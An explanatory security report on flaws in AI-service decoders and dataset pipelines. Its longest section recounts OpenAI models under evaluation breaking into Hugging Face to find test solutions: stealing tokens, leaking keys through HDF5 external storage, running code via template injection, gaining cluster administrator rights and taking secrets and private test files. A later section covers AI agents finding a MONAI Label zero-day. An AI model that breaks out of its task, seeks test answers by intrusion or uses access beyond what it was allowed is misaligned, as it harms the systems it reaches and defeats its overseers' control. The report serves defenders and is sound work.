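The FlashPix flaw is the most worrying for a service that accepts uploads. Pillow recognises the format from a file's contents, so a server that checks only for a .jpg extension could still open a malicious FlashPix file. The attack requires no action from a victim, but it does not work on servers without olefile installed.

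The EPS flaw depends on the file's name, not the picture. Pillow passed the name to Ghostscript without checking it, and Ghostscript could interpret a crafted name as instructions pointing to a second file that contained the attacker's commands. Pillow's maintainers rated the flaw moderate because the attacker has to control the name, while its score in the CVE record is 9.2. The lower rating seems right for a server that gives each upload a random name, but the higher score is more accurate if the server keeps the customer's file name.

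Anthropic found the thumbnail flaw with Claude, and the security firm Ada Logics checked it by hand. The TIFF flaw had been in Pillow since 2013. As of October 23, The Hacker News knew of no attacks using any of the flaws.

### Why inventories miss decoders

Companies commonly look for vulnerable software by comparing a list of their components with published advisories. The list often comes from a lockfile, which records the exact packages a project installs. Cornelißen points out that none of Discourse's lockfiles listed libheif, because it had come with ImageMagick and the Debian Linux system the container was based on.

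A scan of the whole container would have found the library but might have missed the flaw. The libheif project had changed the faulty code the year before without labelling the change as a security fix, so Debian had not added it to its older version. Scanners that relied on CVE records could not have detected the flaw until its record appeared on May 19, 2026, with a severity score of 7.1. Debian released a repaired package on August 8, eleven days after Discourse published its advisory.

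The JPEG 2000 overflow in vLLM was in the copy of FFmpeg bundled in the OpenCV package, but the part of GitHub's advisory that scanners read names only vLLM. The advisory would not alert the owner of another program that uses the same OpenCV package. The registry for the programming language Julia avoids this problem for libheif by listing the library as its own package, so JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-1096* can name the library and the version that fixes it.

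Owners who know about a flaw can still fail to remove it. Rootxharsh and colleagues warn that updating Discourse through its web page may leave the old libheif in place, because the library is part of the container image. The owner has to rebuild the whole container to replace it.

A useful inventory therefore has to cover the compiled libraries in the finished container, including copies inside other packages. It also helps to send the service a sample file in each format and record which decoder opens it, because a package list doesn't show the path a file takes.

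### Refusing formats

The simplest defence is to accept fewer image formats, because an attacker cannot exploit a decoder that never runs. Vercel did this when it stopped processing AVIF. An AI service cannot pass a picture on unchanged, because the model takes pixels as input, so it has to refuse the format or have the customer's device convert the picture first. Even then, the server must reject the original format, because an attacker can bypass the official app and send a file directly.

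Few customers would miss FlashPix if an operator refused it, but refusing HEIF would inconvenience many iPhone users. The operator has to restrict the decoder itself, because a file's extension may be false. Pillow lets a program specify which formats to open, and ImageMagick's security policy can do the same. For video, the operator also has to restrict the compression methods inside the wrapper, or a service that accepts ordinary .mov files could still decode JPEG 2000 frames.

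### Is a re-encoder just another decoder?

Another option is re-encoding, in which a separate program decodes the upload and passes a clean copy to the inference server. However, an attacker can target the decoder in that program instead.

Recent flaws support the objection. NVD's *CVE-2026-62291 Detail* describes heap corruption in libheif during an ordinary decode and re-encode. The library did not check the dimensions of a picture's transparency layer, which could be much larger than the picture itself. Pillow's TIFF flaw occurs while the program saves the new copy.

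Re-encoding can also leak secrets to the attacker. Rapid7 describes another libheif flaw, CVE-2026-47247, which copied leftover memory into the decoded picture as visible pixels. If the website published the converted picture, the attacker could download it and recover passwords or memory addresses from the pixels. *WordPress libheif RCE* (Tiron, 2026) describes an attack on the publishing software WordPress that used returned pixels to get past address randomization, then used a heap overflow to run commands. The attack worked on specific Ubuntu and Debian set-ups.

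Re-encoding inside the main server is a weak defence. It becomes a good one if the re-encoder runs in an isolated process with no keys, no network access and no way to read other customers' files. The process should also have memory and time limits and end after one file. An attacker who takes over the process gains little more than the file they uploaded, unless they also escape the sandbox.

On Linux, a worker created by copying a running process has the same memory layout as the original, so an address leaked from one worker can help an attacker exploit the next. Starting the program afresh for each file gives it a new layout but adds some delay.

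The output should be easy to check, because a compromised worker can send anything it likes. If it returns a JPEG, the inference server has to run another complex decoder on a file that the attacker may control. Raw pixels are safer. A colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with one byte for each of three channels, must contain exactly

1,024 × 1,024 × 3 = 3,145,728 bytes,

and the server can reject any other length. Raw pixels take up more space than a JPEG, but the server needs them in that form anyway.

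A separate container is not enough if it has the wrong permissions. Jaiswal describes how PostHog, an analytics company, took screenshots in a worker container with the browser's sandbox turned off. The container had access to the production database, so an attacker who executed code in the worker could have reached the data there too.

### Memory-safe decoders

Decoders written in a memory-safe language such as Rust would prevent most overflows and many memory leaks. Such decoders exist for common picture formats, but replacing the code for every audio and video format would take much longer. Fast video decoders also tend to use hand-written assembly code, which the compiler cannot check. A new decoder may produce slightly different pixels, so the operator would need to test whether the model's answers change.

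The main flaws above show where each remedy would help:

| Flaw | Refuse the format | Isolated re-encoding | Memory-safe decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG 2000 overflow in vLLM | Prevents it | Limits the damage | Prevents it |
| libheif overflow on OpenAI's forum | Prevents it | Limits the damage | Prevents it |
| libheif memory copied into pixels | Prevents it | Limits what can leak | Probably prevents it |
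| Pillow's EPS file-name flaw | Prevents it | Limits the damage | No effect |
| Pillow's TIFF-saving flaw | Only if the service also stops saving TIFFs | Limits the damage | No effect unless the encoder is memory-safe too |

Operators should start by refusing formats they don't need, since this takes little effort and removes whole decoders. For the remaining formats, isolation is the better priority for now because it works with existing decoders and limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. Memory-safe decoders are worth adopting where they exist, but they should still run in the isolated process.

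Isolation also makes attacks easier to notice if the operator counts worker crashes. Some of Hacktron's attempts succeeded only after thousands of uploads, and image processing at the targets crashed repeatedly. As far as Hacktron knows, only Shopify noticed.

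## Dataset-processing pipelines and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

A site that hosts datasets uses programs, together called a dataset pipeline, to open and process files from strangers, usually before anyone asks to see them. In July 2026, intruders used malicious datasets to break into Hugging Face's pipeline. Within a day they had administrator rights inside the company's internal systems.

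### From an upload to a preview

When someone uploads a dataset to the Hugging Face Hub, the site shows visitors its first rows and lets them search the text. Hugging Face's *Server infrastructure* describes how this works. Jobs wait in a queue, programs called workers carry them out, and a database stores the results so that the site can display them immediately. The work has roughly four stages:

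1. **Fetch.** A worker finds out which parts the dataset has and loads the files that its configuration points to.
2. **Convert.** It turns the dataset into Parquet, a format that stores tables column by column, and publishes the converted files back to the Hub.
3. **Preview.** It saves the first 100 rows in the database.
4. **Index.** It builds a search index. For very large datasets this covers only the first 5 gigabytes, according to MotherDuck's *Boosting datasets discoverability for AI using DuckDB*.

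The pipeline needs credentials at each stage. It needs write access to the Hub to publish the converted files and database access to save the preview. Hugging Face's *Dataset viewer documentation* explains that the pipeline also converts private datasets for paying customers, so it needs to read private data. A worker that parses a stranger's file may therefore hold credentials for other people's data. An image decoder is much easier to isolate because it needs no such credentials.

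### A blocked request and a file that pointed elsewhere

The intruders were OpenAI models under evaluation, running as many separate software agents that were looking for the solutions to their test. On July 10 they found 14 working user tokens in a public dataset, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The tokens gave them accounts that could upload. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* found that they also tried to write programs to get past the sign-up test for new accounts, so revoking leaked tokens would probably only have delayed them.

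The agents first tried server-side request forgery by uploading a dataset configuration that pointed the worker at the cloud metadata service. The loader checked web addresses against a list of permitted destinations and rejected this one, according to Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*. The list covered only web addresses, so it did not apply to paths on the worker's own disk.

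The agents then turned to HDF5, a format for large scientific arrays. An HDF5 file normally contains both a description of an array and the numbers themselves. With a feature called external raw storage, the file contains only the description and the name of another file that holds the numbers, so a laboratory can keep huge measurements in separate files. A program that opens the HDF5 file reads the bytes from the other file and presents them as part of the dataset.

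Heber (2026), executive director of The HDF Group, which maintains the HDF5 format, explains that the agents uploaded valid HDF5 files that pointed to files on Hugging Face's own server as their data. One of these server files was the special file through which Linux exposes a process's environment variables. The worker read it and returned its contents, including the worker's keys, through the ordinary preview. The agents obtained the worker's source code the same way. According to OpenAI's record, they uploaded the dataset at 04:35 UTC on July 11 and had the worker's secrets three minutes later.

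A check for malformed files would not have helped, because these files were well-formed. The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* therefore objects to the phrase "HDF5 vulnerability" and puts the fault in the service that processed untrusted files. That is right about external storage, which worked as the format's specification describes. But OpenAI also reports that an agent later used a different HDF5 technique to make a worker return neighbouring heap memory. This out-of-bounds read presumably did come from a flaw in the code that reads the files.

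Turning off external storage would have stopped the first leak, but HDF5 would still have been unsafe for untrusted files, because external links, virtual datasets and plugins can also reach outside the file. The HDF Group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* asks developers which of these features a special mode for untrusted files should reject. Keeping keys out of environment variables would have given broader protection, since the agents would then have obtained the source code but not the keys.

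Hugging Face's own datasets library had a similar flaw at the time, CVE-2026-66007. Metadata in a dataset can name the file that belongs to each row. MITRE's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026) explains that the library did not check this name before adding it to the path of the dataset's folder. This allowed path traversal, in which a crafted name could lead out of the folder to any local file. That file's contents then ended up in the saved or published copy of the dataset. Neither company has linked this flaw to the intrusion.

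OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 6.9, assuming a victim must take an active step, such as processing the dataset. A pipeline takes that step automatically for every upload, so the score would understate the flaw's severity there.

### A number field that ran code

A template is a text with placeholders, such as a letter with a blank after "Dear" for the name. A program called a template engine fills them in. Many engines also evaluate expressions inside the placeholders, so they can add up a bill or format a date. Template injection occurs when a program lets an outsider write part of the template instead of only supplying the values.

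Template injection can be as serious as loading a malicious pickle. CERT Coordination Center's *Server-Side Template Injection (SSTI) vulnerability exist in Genshi* (2026) describes a template engine that passes expressions to Python's evaluator and gives them access to Python's built-in functions, so anyone who can write an expression in a template can run code on the server. The mistake is common, and CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 462 vulnerabilities of this type.

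Hugging Face's loader accepted reference files for fsspec, a Python library that opens files wherever they are stored. A reference file describes a dataset as a list of pieces, each with a location, a starting position and a length. It can contain Jinja2 templates, which avoid the need to write out similar entries individually. According to Hatagale, the agents put a template in the starting-position field, which should have contained a number. The software evaluated the template and ran the agents' Python code inside the worker.

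The first command ran at 16:07 UTC on July 11, about eleven and a half hours after the first leak. The agents already had the worker's source code, which may well have helped them find this flaw.

Accepting only digits in that field would have blocked this attack. Jinja2 has a sandbox that restricts what expressions can do, but OpenAI reports that the loader did not use it. The sandbox would have been a weaker fix, since it has had flaws of its own. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1472* (2026) describes one that let an attacker bypass it by controlling both a template's text and its file name. A service that doesn't need templates in uploaded data is safer if it never evaluates them.

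Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described both entry routes as ways to run code. The company's second account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, corrected this. According to its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the HDF5 route only read files.

The correction affects how operators can detect such an attack. The security company Elastic recommends watching for workers that start shells or download tools, which they rarely need to do. This rule could have caught the template injection but not the HDF5 leak, in which the worker started no new program. To detect the leak, an operator would have had to monitor which files the worker opened.

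### From one worker to the internal clusters

Hugging Face runs its workers on Kubernetes, which groups containers into pods and runs the pods on machines called nodes. Nodes under common control form a cluster. Once the agents could run code in a pod, that code could contact the metadata service directly, bypassing the allow-list.

The first time in the table below comes from OpenAI's report. The others come from Hugging Face's timeline, as cited in Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026).

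| Time (UTC) | What the agents did | Control that would have blocked this step |
|---|---|---|
| July 11, by 17:58 | Obtained cloud credentials from several workers | No access from pods to the metadata service |
| July 11, 19:53 | Started a privileged pod that could read and write the host's files, and gained root | A rule that rejects privileged pods |
| July 11, 20:23 | Read one stored secret that contained 136 production keys | Separate secrets, each readable only by the program that needs it |
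| July 11, 21:23 | Used a stolen key to add a compromised node to the company's private network | Approval for each new device |
| July 11, 22:43 | Used a shared credential with administrator rights | A separate, limited credential for each cluster |
| July 12, 23:08 | Created a token that could change source code | Read-only access for automated accounts |

The credentials from the metadata service gave the agents little access on their own. OpenAI reports that an agent using one set could read only its own node and pod, and that requests for the cluster's secrets failed. But a node can request tokens for the programs that run on it. One of those programs was a storage driver, and Hatagale reports that its role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster. No rule blocked privileged pods, so the agents used the driver's permissions to eventually take over eleven nodes.

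The shared credential did even more damage. It belonged to a connector, a program staff use to reach the clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that a set-up error had put the connector's account in the group with unrestricted rights. Hatagale reports that the agents gained administrator rights on two clusters within one second. OpenAI more cautiously describes administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and the creation of a privileged pod in another. Either way, separate credentials for each cluster would have contained the theft.

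Most controls in the table would have blocked only one route. Hatagale expects that a ban on privileged pods would have made the agents use a less powerful pod rather than give up. Controls near the end would also have come too late to protect the secrets already lost.

Splitting the worker's job between two programs is the best candidate for a single control. One program would parse the upload in an isolated process without keys, like the picture re-encoder, and write the converted table to a local folder. The other would hold the keys and publish the table, but never parse an upload. The HDF5 file would then have returned no secrets, and the template would have given the agents control of a process containing only their own dataset.

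Isolation is harder to apply to datasets than to pictures. A dataset can refer to files elsewhere, so the trusted program has to fetch them first, and it needs an allow-list that covers local paths as well as web addresses. It also has to check the converted table before publishing it.

### What the agents took

According to the summary that Schneier on Security quotes, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain test challenges and solutions. They also read records of search queries made to the dataset service. Customers' other models, datasets, packages and Spaces (small applications hosted on the Hub) were unaffected. On July 16 Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers.

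Hugging Face's own losses were larger. OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 dataset workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging platform. The agents also downloaded private test files of 16 and 731 megabytes.

Accounts of what happened to the source code differ. The first disclosure called the company's published software "verified clean". The second confirmed that the agents had been able to change source code, but a review found no unauthorised commits or branches, according to noze. OpenAI reports that the agents did modify a private repository and open a draft pull request, which triggered an automated test run. Someone then closed the request and deleted the branch, so nothing reached the published software. These accounts are consistent if the review covered only what remained after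 the deletion.

noze also reports that network records ruled out bulk copying from the internal database. *Plain English*, an essay on the incident, urges caution about such findings: *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that an absence of bulk copying in the logs someone reviewed does not prove that no data left. The warning is apt here, because the agents retrieved much of their output through Hugging Face's own public interface and datasets, where it could pass for ordinary use.

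A hostile intruder could have done much more damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the second account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hatagale reports that it sent destructive cloud commands only in a test mode that changes nothing. When it tried to make real changes to cloud resources, the permissions on the account it used blocked them.

### An alert that nobody received

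Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and the combination of signals revealed the intrusion. However, the system did not raise the alert's priority, so it did not page the on-call staff. noze describes this as a failure to connect the signals, but Hatagale says the system connected them and then failed to escalate the alert. Hatagale's version fits better with the first disclosure and with the fix, which gets serious alerts to a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

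The first leak occurred on Saturday, July 11. The agents' last recorded action came almost 58 hours later, at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut their network access. The first command on a worker came 3 hours and 46 minutes before the privileged pod. A person who received the alert soon after that command could have shut down the workers before the agents gained root, although the keys from the first leak would still have been stolen.

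To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face first sent its logs to commercial models hosted by other companies. The providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. The agents had split up, scrambled and compressed much of their output, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets. The model recovered the rest using the key, which the agents had left in their own logs.

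SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises companies to test their investigation tools on real malicious material before an incident. Hugging Face does not want providers to abandon their filters. Attackers could easily bypass a filter that made an exception whenever a user claimed to be investigating an attack, so a model approved in advance and run in-house is more dependable for now.

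The company closed both entry routes, rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the affected credentials and tightened its rules on which pods may start. According to noze, it also blocked pods throughout the cluster from reaching the metadata service. Replacing the stolen tokens alone would not have been enough, because the agents had also taken a key that signs identity tokens and could keep making valid new ones with it.

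### Ordinary flaws at unusual speed

trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* argues that defenders should concentrate on the pipeline and treat the autonomous attacker as secondary. SANS Internet Storm Center similarly calls the techniques "mundane". Chizhik (2026), in *Hugging Face Hacked*, compares a dataset pipeline to a build server, a machine that compiles and tests new code automatically. Companies already expect build servers to run code they don't fully trust, and Chizhik thinks pipelines for outside data need the same controls.

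This view is well supported. None of the controls in the table is new, and each would have worked the same way against a human intruder. The three minutes between the upload and the leak reflect the speed of Hugging Face's own pipeline as much as that of the agents.

Hugging Face puts more weight on the attacker, arguing that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Its replay of the incident, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, counts 17,613 recorded actions between July 9 and July 13. According to noze's daily figures, 7,677 of them took place on July 11, about one every 11 seconds. Hatagale notes that only 56 actions removed data, and argues that a defence that judges each action separately will fail against an attacker who can still succeed after thousands of mistakes.

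The total somewhat exaggerates the assault on Hugging Face, because 4,914 of the actions date from the first two days, before any worker had leaked a secret. The rate is also unremarkable, since a simple scanning program can send far more requests. But a scanner repeats a fixed set of tests, while these agents changed their approach when the allow-list stopped them and shared what they found. Within 26 minutes of the first leak, one agent had posted the stolen keys for the others to use. Swarm traces puts the number of agents at about 700.

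The number of agents also made them easier to notice. Elastic lists signs that distinguish the agents from a careful human operator, such as repeating actions that had already succeeded and following a skilled attack with a malformed command. No one has had a human team attack the same pipeline, so we cannot measure how much the automation added.

The view that these were ordinary flaws is the better guide to what companies should fix, but the agents' persistence matters more in deciding how soon. A company might once have tolerated an over-privileged storage driver or a shared administrator credential, assuming that an intruder would need time and patience to find it, but the agents found both on the same Saturday.

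## Zero-day exploitation and the time left to patch

How quickly an owner has to act on a flaw depends on whether a fix exists and whether attackers are already using the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before its maintainers have a fix, so the maintainers have had zero days to prepare. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability that still works against systems whose owners have not installed the fix. Owners can remove an n-day by updating, but with a zero-day they can only limit who can reach the software and what an intruder could do there, usually without knowing that anything is wrong.

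### What counts as a zero-day

Some flaws become public before they have a fix. LMCache's pickle flaw was public without one for up to nine days in October. If attackers exploit such a flaw before the fix arrives, it is also a zero-day, but owners have had a warning. If the maintainers deny that there is a flaw, as Anyscale did with Ray, a fix may never come.

| Status | Publicly known? | Fix available? | Example |
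|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day | Usually not | No, and attackers are already using the flaw | MONAI Label, September 2026 |
| Disclosed flaw without a fix | Yes | Not yet | LMCache, October 2026 |
| Disputed flaw | Yes | No, because the maintainers see nothing to fix | Ray, from 2023 |
| N-day | Yes | Yes, but some owners haven't installed it | LMDeploy, April 2026 |

A flaw is not a zero-day if a fix was out by the time it was announced and nobody had exploited it before then, though people often use the term for any newly announced flaw. For example, NVIDIA had already fixed the Triton chain when it was announced in August 2025, and there were no known attacks.

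The difference between a zero-day and an n-day matters most for software that many owners install separately. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they used flaws that had no fix yet, but once Hugging Face fixed them, customers did not have to install anything.

### How AI agents found the MONAI Label flaw

MONAI Label is an open-source server that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models. The evidence that attackers exploited a zero-day in it comes largely from the attackers' own records. On September 10, 2026, Amazon's security researchers found a server on the open internet running Cairn, an open-source framework that directs AI agents in testing other systems' defences. Greig (2026) reports in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* that the researchers could read the operator's prompts and a history of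 the agents' actions.

The operator gave the agents a list of addresses and the goal "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on the target. The agents chose the steps themselves. Their campaign began on September 8, lasted about 48 hours and mostly failed. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they spent 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's database without getting in. They also tried more than 30,000 combinations of user names and passwords on another university's GPU server, without success.

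The next target ran MONAI Label, which stores an uploaded scan under a name that the sender supplies. The server added this name to the path of its storage folder and wrote the file without checking that the resulting path was still inside the folder. This is path traversal, the same flaw as in Hugging Face's datasets library, but here it let an outsider write files rather than read them. By default, MONAI Label required no login. Enabling login would not have been a complete defence, because an ordinary annotator's account was enough to exploit the flaw, according to Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026).

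The agents went from mapping the server's functions to writing files on it in about 11 minutes. They gained root in a later session, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), although some reports say it happened within those 11 minutes. To gain root, the agents planted a file that Python runs whenever it starts, then used the server's training function to start a new Python process. That process ran as root, so the agents' code did too. The same steps would have given them less access on a server running under a limited account.

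The flaw was a new instance of a known type of mistake. MONAI, a separate library from the same project, had similar flaws. GitHub's *MONAI does not prevent path traversal, potentially leading to arbitrary file writes* (2025) describes one in how the library unpacked compressed archives, and GitHub's *MONAI has Path Traversal (Zip Slip) in NGC Private Bundle Download* (2026) describes another in a download function. Testing an upload field for path traversal is a standard step in security checks. Much of the agents' speed was therefore due to an easy target, since the same agents made no progress in 16 hours against the database.

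Amazon has high confidence that this was a zero-day because it found no earlier fix, advisory or mention of the flaw. Somebody else may have known about it privately, but it would still have been a zero-day because no fix existed.

The takeover of one server is well established, but it is less certain whether there was a second victim. The operator later gave the agents a connection into a second university's network, which ran the same software. Greig reports this as a second breach, while The Hacker News writes that Amazon believes the breach happened but has not confirmed it.

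### The evidence for a link to China

Amazon attributes the campaign with moderate confidence to a China-linked actor. The prompts were in Simplified Chinese, the server's clock was set to China Standard Time, and the targets were universities in East Asia outside mainland China. Amazon named no group and did not establish that a government was involved.

Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, points out that language and clock settings are easy to fake, so the choice of targets is stronger evidence. But Amazon is also inferring that these universities would interest China. An operator careless enough to leave the control panel open seems unlikely to have planted false clues, although someone who wanted the clues found would also have left it open. "Moderate confidence" seems about right, and headlines that call the attackers Chinese without qualification go too far.

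Anyone can download Cairn, so its use does not help identify an attacker. Google saw it in intrusions at US aerospace companies, and the security company Gambit documented a financially motivated operator who used it against online retailers.

Reed also notes that Amazon's report never mentions MONAI Label. The maintainers' advisory provides the link by crediting Amazon's disclosure account. The public record, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026), dates the exploitation to September 2026 and gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8. Together, the advisory and the record leave little doubt that Amazon's report describes the MONAI Label flaw.

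### When a patched version appeared

Reports disagree about whether owners can install a fix. The dates explain why:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 8 | The agents' campaign begins |
| October 19 | The maintainers add a fix to the public source code |
| November 18 | The maintainers publish an advisory that lists no fixed version |
| November 20 | Amazon publishes its report |
| November 22 | Version 0.8.6 comes out with the fix |
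| November 23 | CISA adds the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities |
| November 25 | Version 0.8.8 fixes two more critical flaws |
| November 26 | CISA's deadline for US federal agencies |

The advisory for the MONAI Label flaw is dated November 18, which Ferris (2026), in *Cairn AI agents found a MONAI Label zero-day on their own*, mistakenly gave as the date the maintainers patched it. The Hacker News correctly reported on November 21 that no fixed version was available to install, but one came out the next day. Owners should install 0.8.8 or later, because 0.8.6 leaves the two other critical flaws open.

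The first release with the fix came 75 days after the campaign began. For the last 34 of those days, the fix was visible in the public source code. Anyone who compared the old code with the new could have worked out the flaw, but people who rely on ordinary releases did not yet have a fixed version to install. The previous release dated from 2024, so the project was evidently not used to publishing new versions quickly.

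Some owners also have to upgrade Python before they can install the new version, because 0.8.6 requires Python 3.11 or later (Trent, 2026, *Security Check-in Quick Hits*). Suriq adds that research groups often start such servers themselves, outside the university's usual system for updates. As with LiteLLM, an update does not remove anything an intruder has already left behind.

According to Reed, CISA's assessment attached to the flaw's public record gave the exploitation status as "none", even though CISA had put the flaw on its list of exploited flaws. An owner whose software reads only that assessment would have missed the warning.

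### LMDeploy, attacked within hours of an advisory

The attack on LMDeploy in April 2026 is a clearer example of an n-day. This inference server lets users send images as links, but its download code did not check whether a link led to an internal address, so an attacker could use it for server-side request forgery. The flaw, CVE-2026-33626, has a severity score of 7.5, and BeyondMachines' *LMDeploy AI Inference Engine Exploited Hours After SSRF Disclosure* lists version 0.12.3 as fixed.

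The Hacker News (2026) reported that attacks began less than 13 hours after the public disclosure. The figure comes from the security company Sysdig, which set up a decoy LMDeploy server soon after the advisory appeared. The decoy recorded its first attack at 03:35 UTC on April 22, 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub published the advisory in its central database. However, the maintainers had already published an advisory in their own repository on April 18, about 84 hours before the attack.

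The shorter figure is still useful because many scanning tools and alert services rely on the central database, and most owners would not have heard of the flaw earlier. But an attacker who followed the project closely had three more days to prepare.

Chizhik (2026) reports in *LMDeploy CVE-2026-33626* that within eight minutes the attacker had used the decoy to probe the cloud metadata service, a Redis database and a MySQL port. Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time. The attacker probably worked from the advisory, which named the faulty function and explained what it failed to check.

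### What a decoy's log can prove

A decoy's log records the time, source address and contents of each request, so Sysdig's log is good evidence that by April 22 someone was trying to exploit the flaw and looking for cloud credentials. It does not show that any real LMDeploy server was attacked, or that such an attack would have succeeded.

The log also does not show when the first attack anywhere occurred. Other servers may have been attacked earlier, so the first attack came at most 12.5 hours after the central advisory. Sysdig set up the decoy after the disclosure, so it could not have recorded any earlier attacks. The evidence is consistent with n-day exploitation but does not rule out earlier zero-day exploitation.

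A decoy already running when attackers start can provide that evidence. Amazon's decoys caught attempts to exploit a flaw in Citrix systems before the public knew of it, according to AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days*. Citrix disclosed the flaw in June 2025. By mid-July, researchers had counted more than 11.5 million attack attempts since the disclosure, CyberScoop reports. A flaw therefore remains dangerous after it stops being a zero-day, although most of these attempts may have come from automated scans and the number that succeeded is unknown.

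To count real victims, investigators need evidence from the attacked machines or from the attacker. In one such case, described in Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack*, an attacker used the Chinese model DeepSeek to pick targets. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, confirmed that the attacker had executed commands on 11 servers running Marimo, a program for interactive Python notebooks. The count includes automated and manual attempts, so it doesn't show how much the model achieved by itself.

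### How long the average machine stays exposed

Suppose owners install a fix at an even rate over 30 days, or 720 hours, and attacks begin 12.5 hours after the disclosure. A machine is exposed from the first attacks until its owner installs the fix. The few machines updated in the first 12.5 hours, about 1.7% of the total, are never exposed. The others are exposed for anything from 0 to 707.5 hours, or 353.75 hours on average. The average over all machines is therefore

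(707.5 ÷ 720) × 353.75 = 707.5² ÷ (2 × 720) ≈ 348 hours,

which is about two weeks. If attacks began immediately, the average would be 360 hours, so the attackers' delay of half a day helps very little. Faster installation helps much more:

| Owners install the fix over | Attacks begin after | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 12.5 hours | 25 hours |
| 30 days | 84 hours | 281 hours |
| 30 days | 12.5 hours | 348 hours |
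| 86 days | 12.5 hours | 1,020 hours |

The last row is closest to what organisations do in practice. Paubox reports that the median time to fully fix a flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities was 43 days in 2025. Patching at an even rate with that median would take 86 days. This is optimistic because it assumes that every machine eventually gets updated, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws that year.

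The calculation gives the time in which an attack could succeed, but not the probability that one will. Attackers may never find an exposed machine, or it may be on a private network they cannot reach.

Exposure to a zero-day begins before a patch exists. Owners of MONAI Label were exposed for 75 days, or 1,800 hours, before version 0.8.6 appeared. If they then installed it at an even rate over 30 days, they would be exposed for another 360 hours on average, for a total of 2,160 hours. Prompt updating can reduce only those 360 hours, a sixth of the total.

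Some of these hours are more dangerous than others. Before November, only one operator is known to have used the MONAI Label flaw, against a short list of universities, whereas anyone could try it after the advisory. Zero-day attacks by criminals can spread much faster. In May 2026, Google described a criminal group planning a mass attack with a zero-day exploit probably built with AI. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, explained in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) that extortion makes it harder to keep using a zero-day for long, so criminals do best to use it quickly. Spies have more reason to save a zero-day for a few valuable targets.

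### Most flaws are never exploited, as far as anyone knows

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, citing the security company VulnCheck, reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

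The low share of flaws known to be exploited, 1.4%, is a good reason not to treat every new flaw as an emergency. But 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is still about 1,400. If the share has stayed the same while the total more than doubled, the number of exploited flaws has more than doubled too. The percentage also includes only detected attacks, and flaws recorded this autumn have had less time to be attacked. A flaw that gives strangers control of an AI server without a login is presumably much more likely than average to be exploited.

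The US government now sorts flaws this way. A directive that CISA (2026) issued on June 10 requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer others. CyberScoop explains that the deadline depends on how many of four criteria a flaw meets. If it meets all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether intruders have already got in. At one large agency that CISA examined, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to Paubox.

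For an agency with 1,000 open flaws, that would mean 10 urgent repairs and 600 that can wait, which is much easier to manage than 1,000 equal priorities. But a list of exploited flaws depends on someone detecting the attacks. CISA listed the MONAI Label flaw 76 days after the agents' campaign began, so sorting by known exploitation could not have protected the first victim.

### Finding flaws faster than maintainers can fix them

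AI can find flaws faster than people can repair them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. A critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

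The final success rate may be higher, because maintainers may have received many of the reports only recently, and some may have fixed a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. But a backlog is to be expected, because a company can search for flaws with as many copies of a model as it can pay for, while a project may have only a few maintainers. If they receive 100 valid reports a week and can fix 20, after ten weeks they will have 800 unrepaired flaws, which would take another 40 weeks to fix even if no more reports arrived.

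Writing the repair is only part of that work. Somebody has to confirm that the report is correct, test the change and publish a release, and then every owner has to install it. MONAI Label's repair was finished 34 days before it was released. AI can write repairs too, which should help, but somebody still has to check them.

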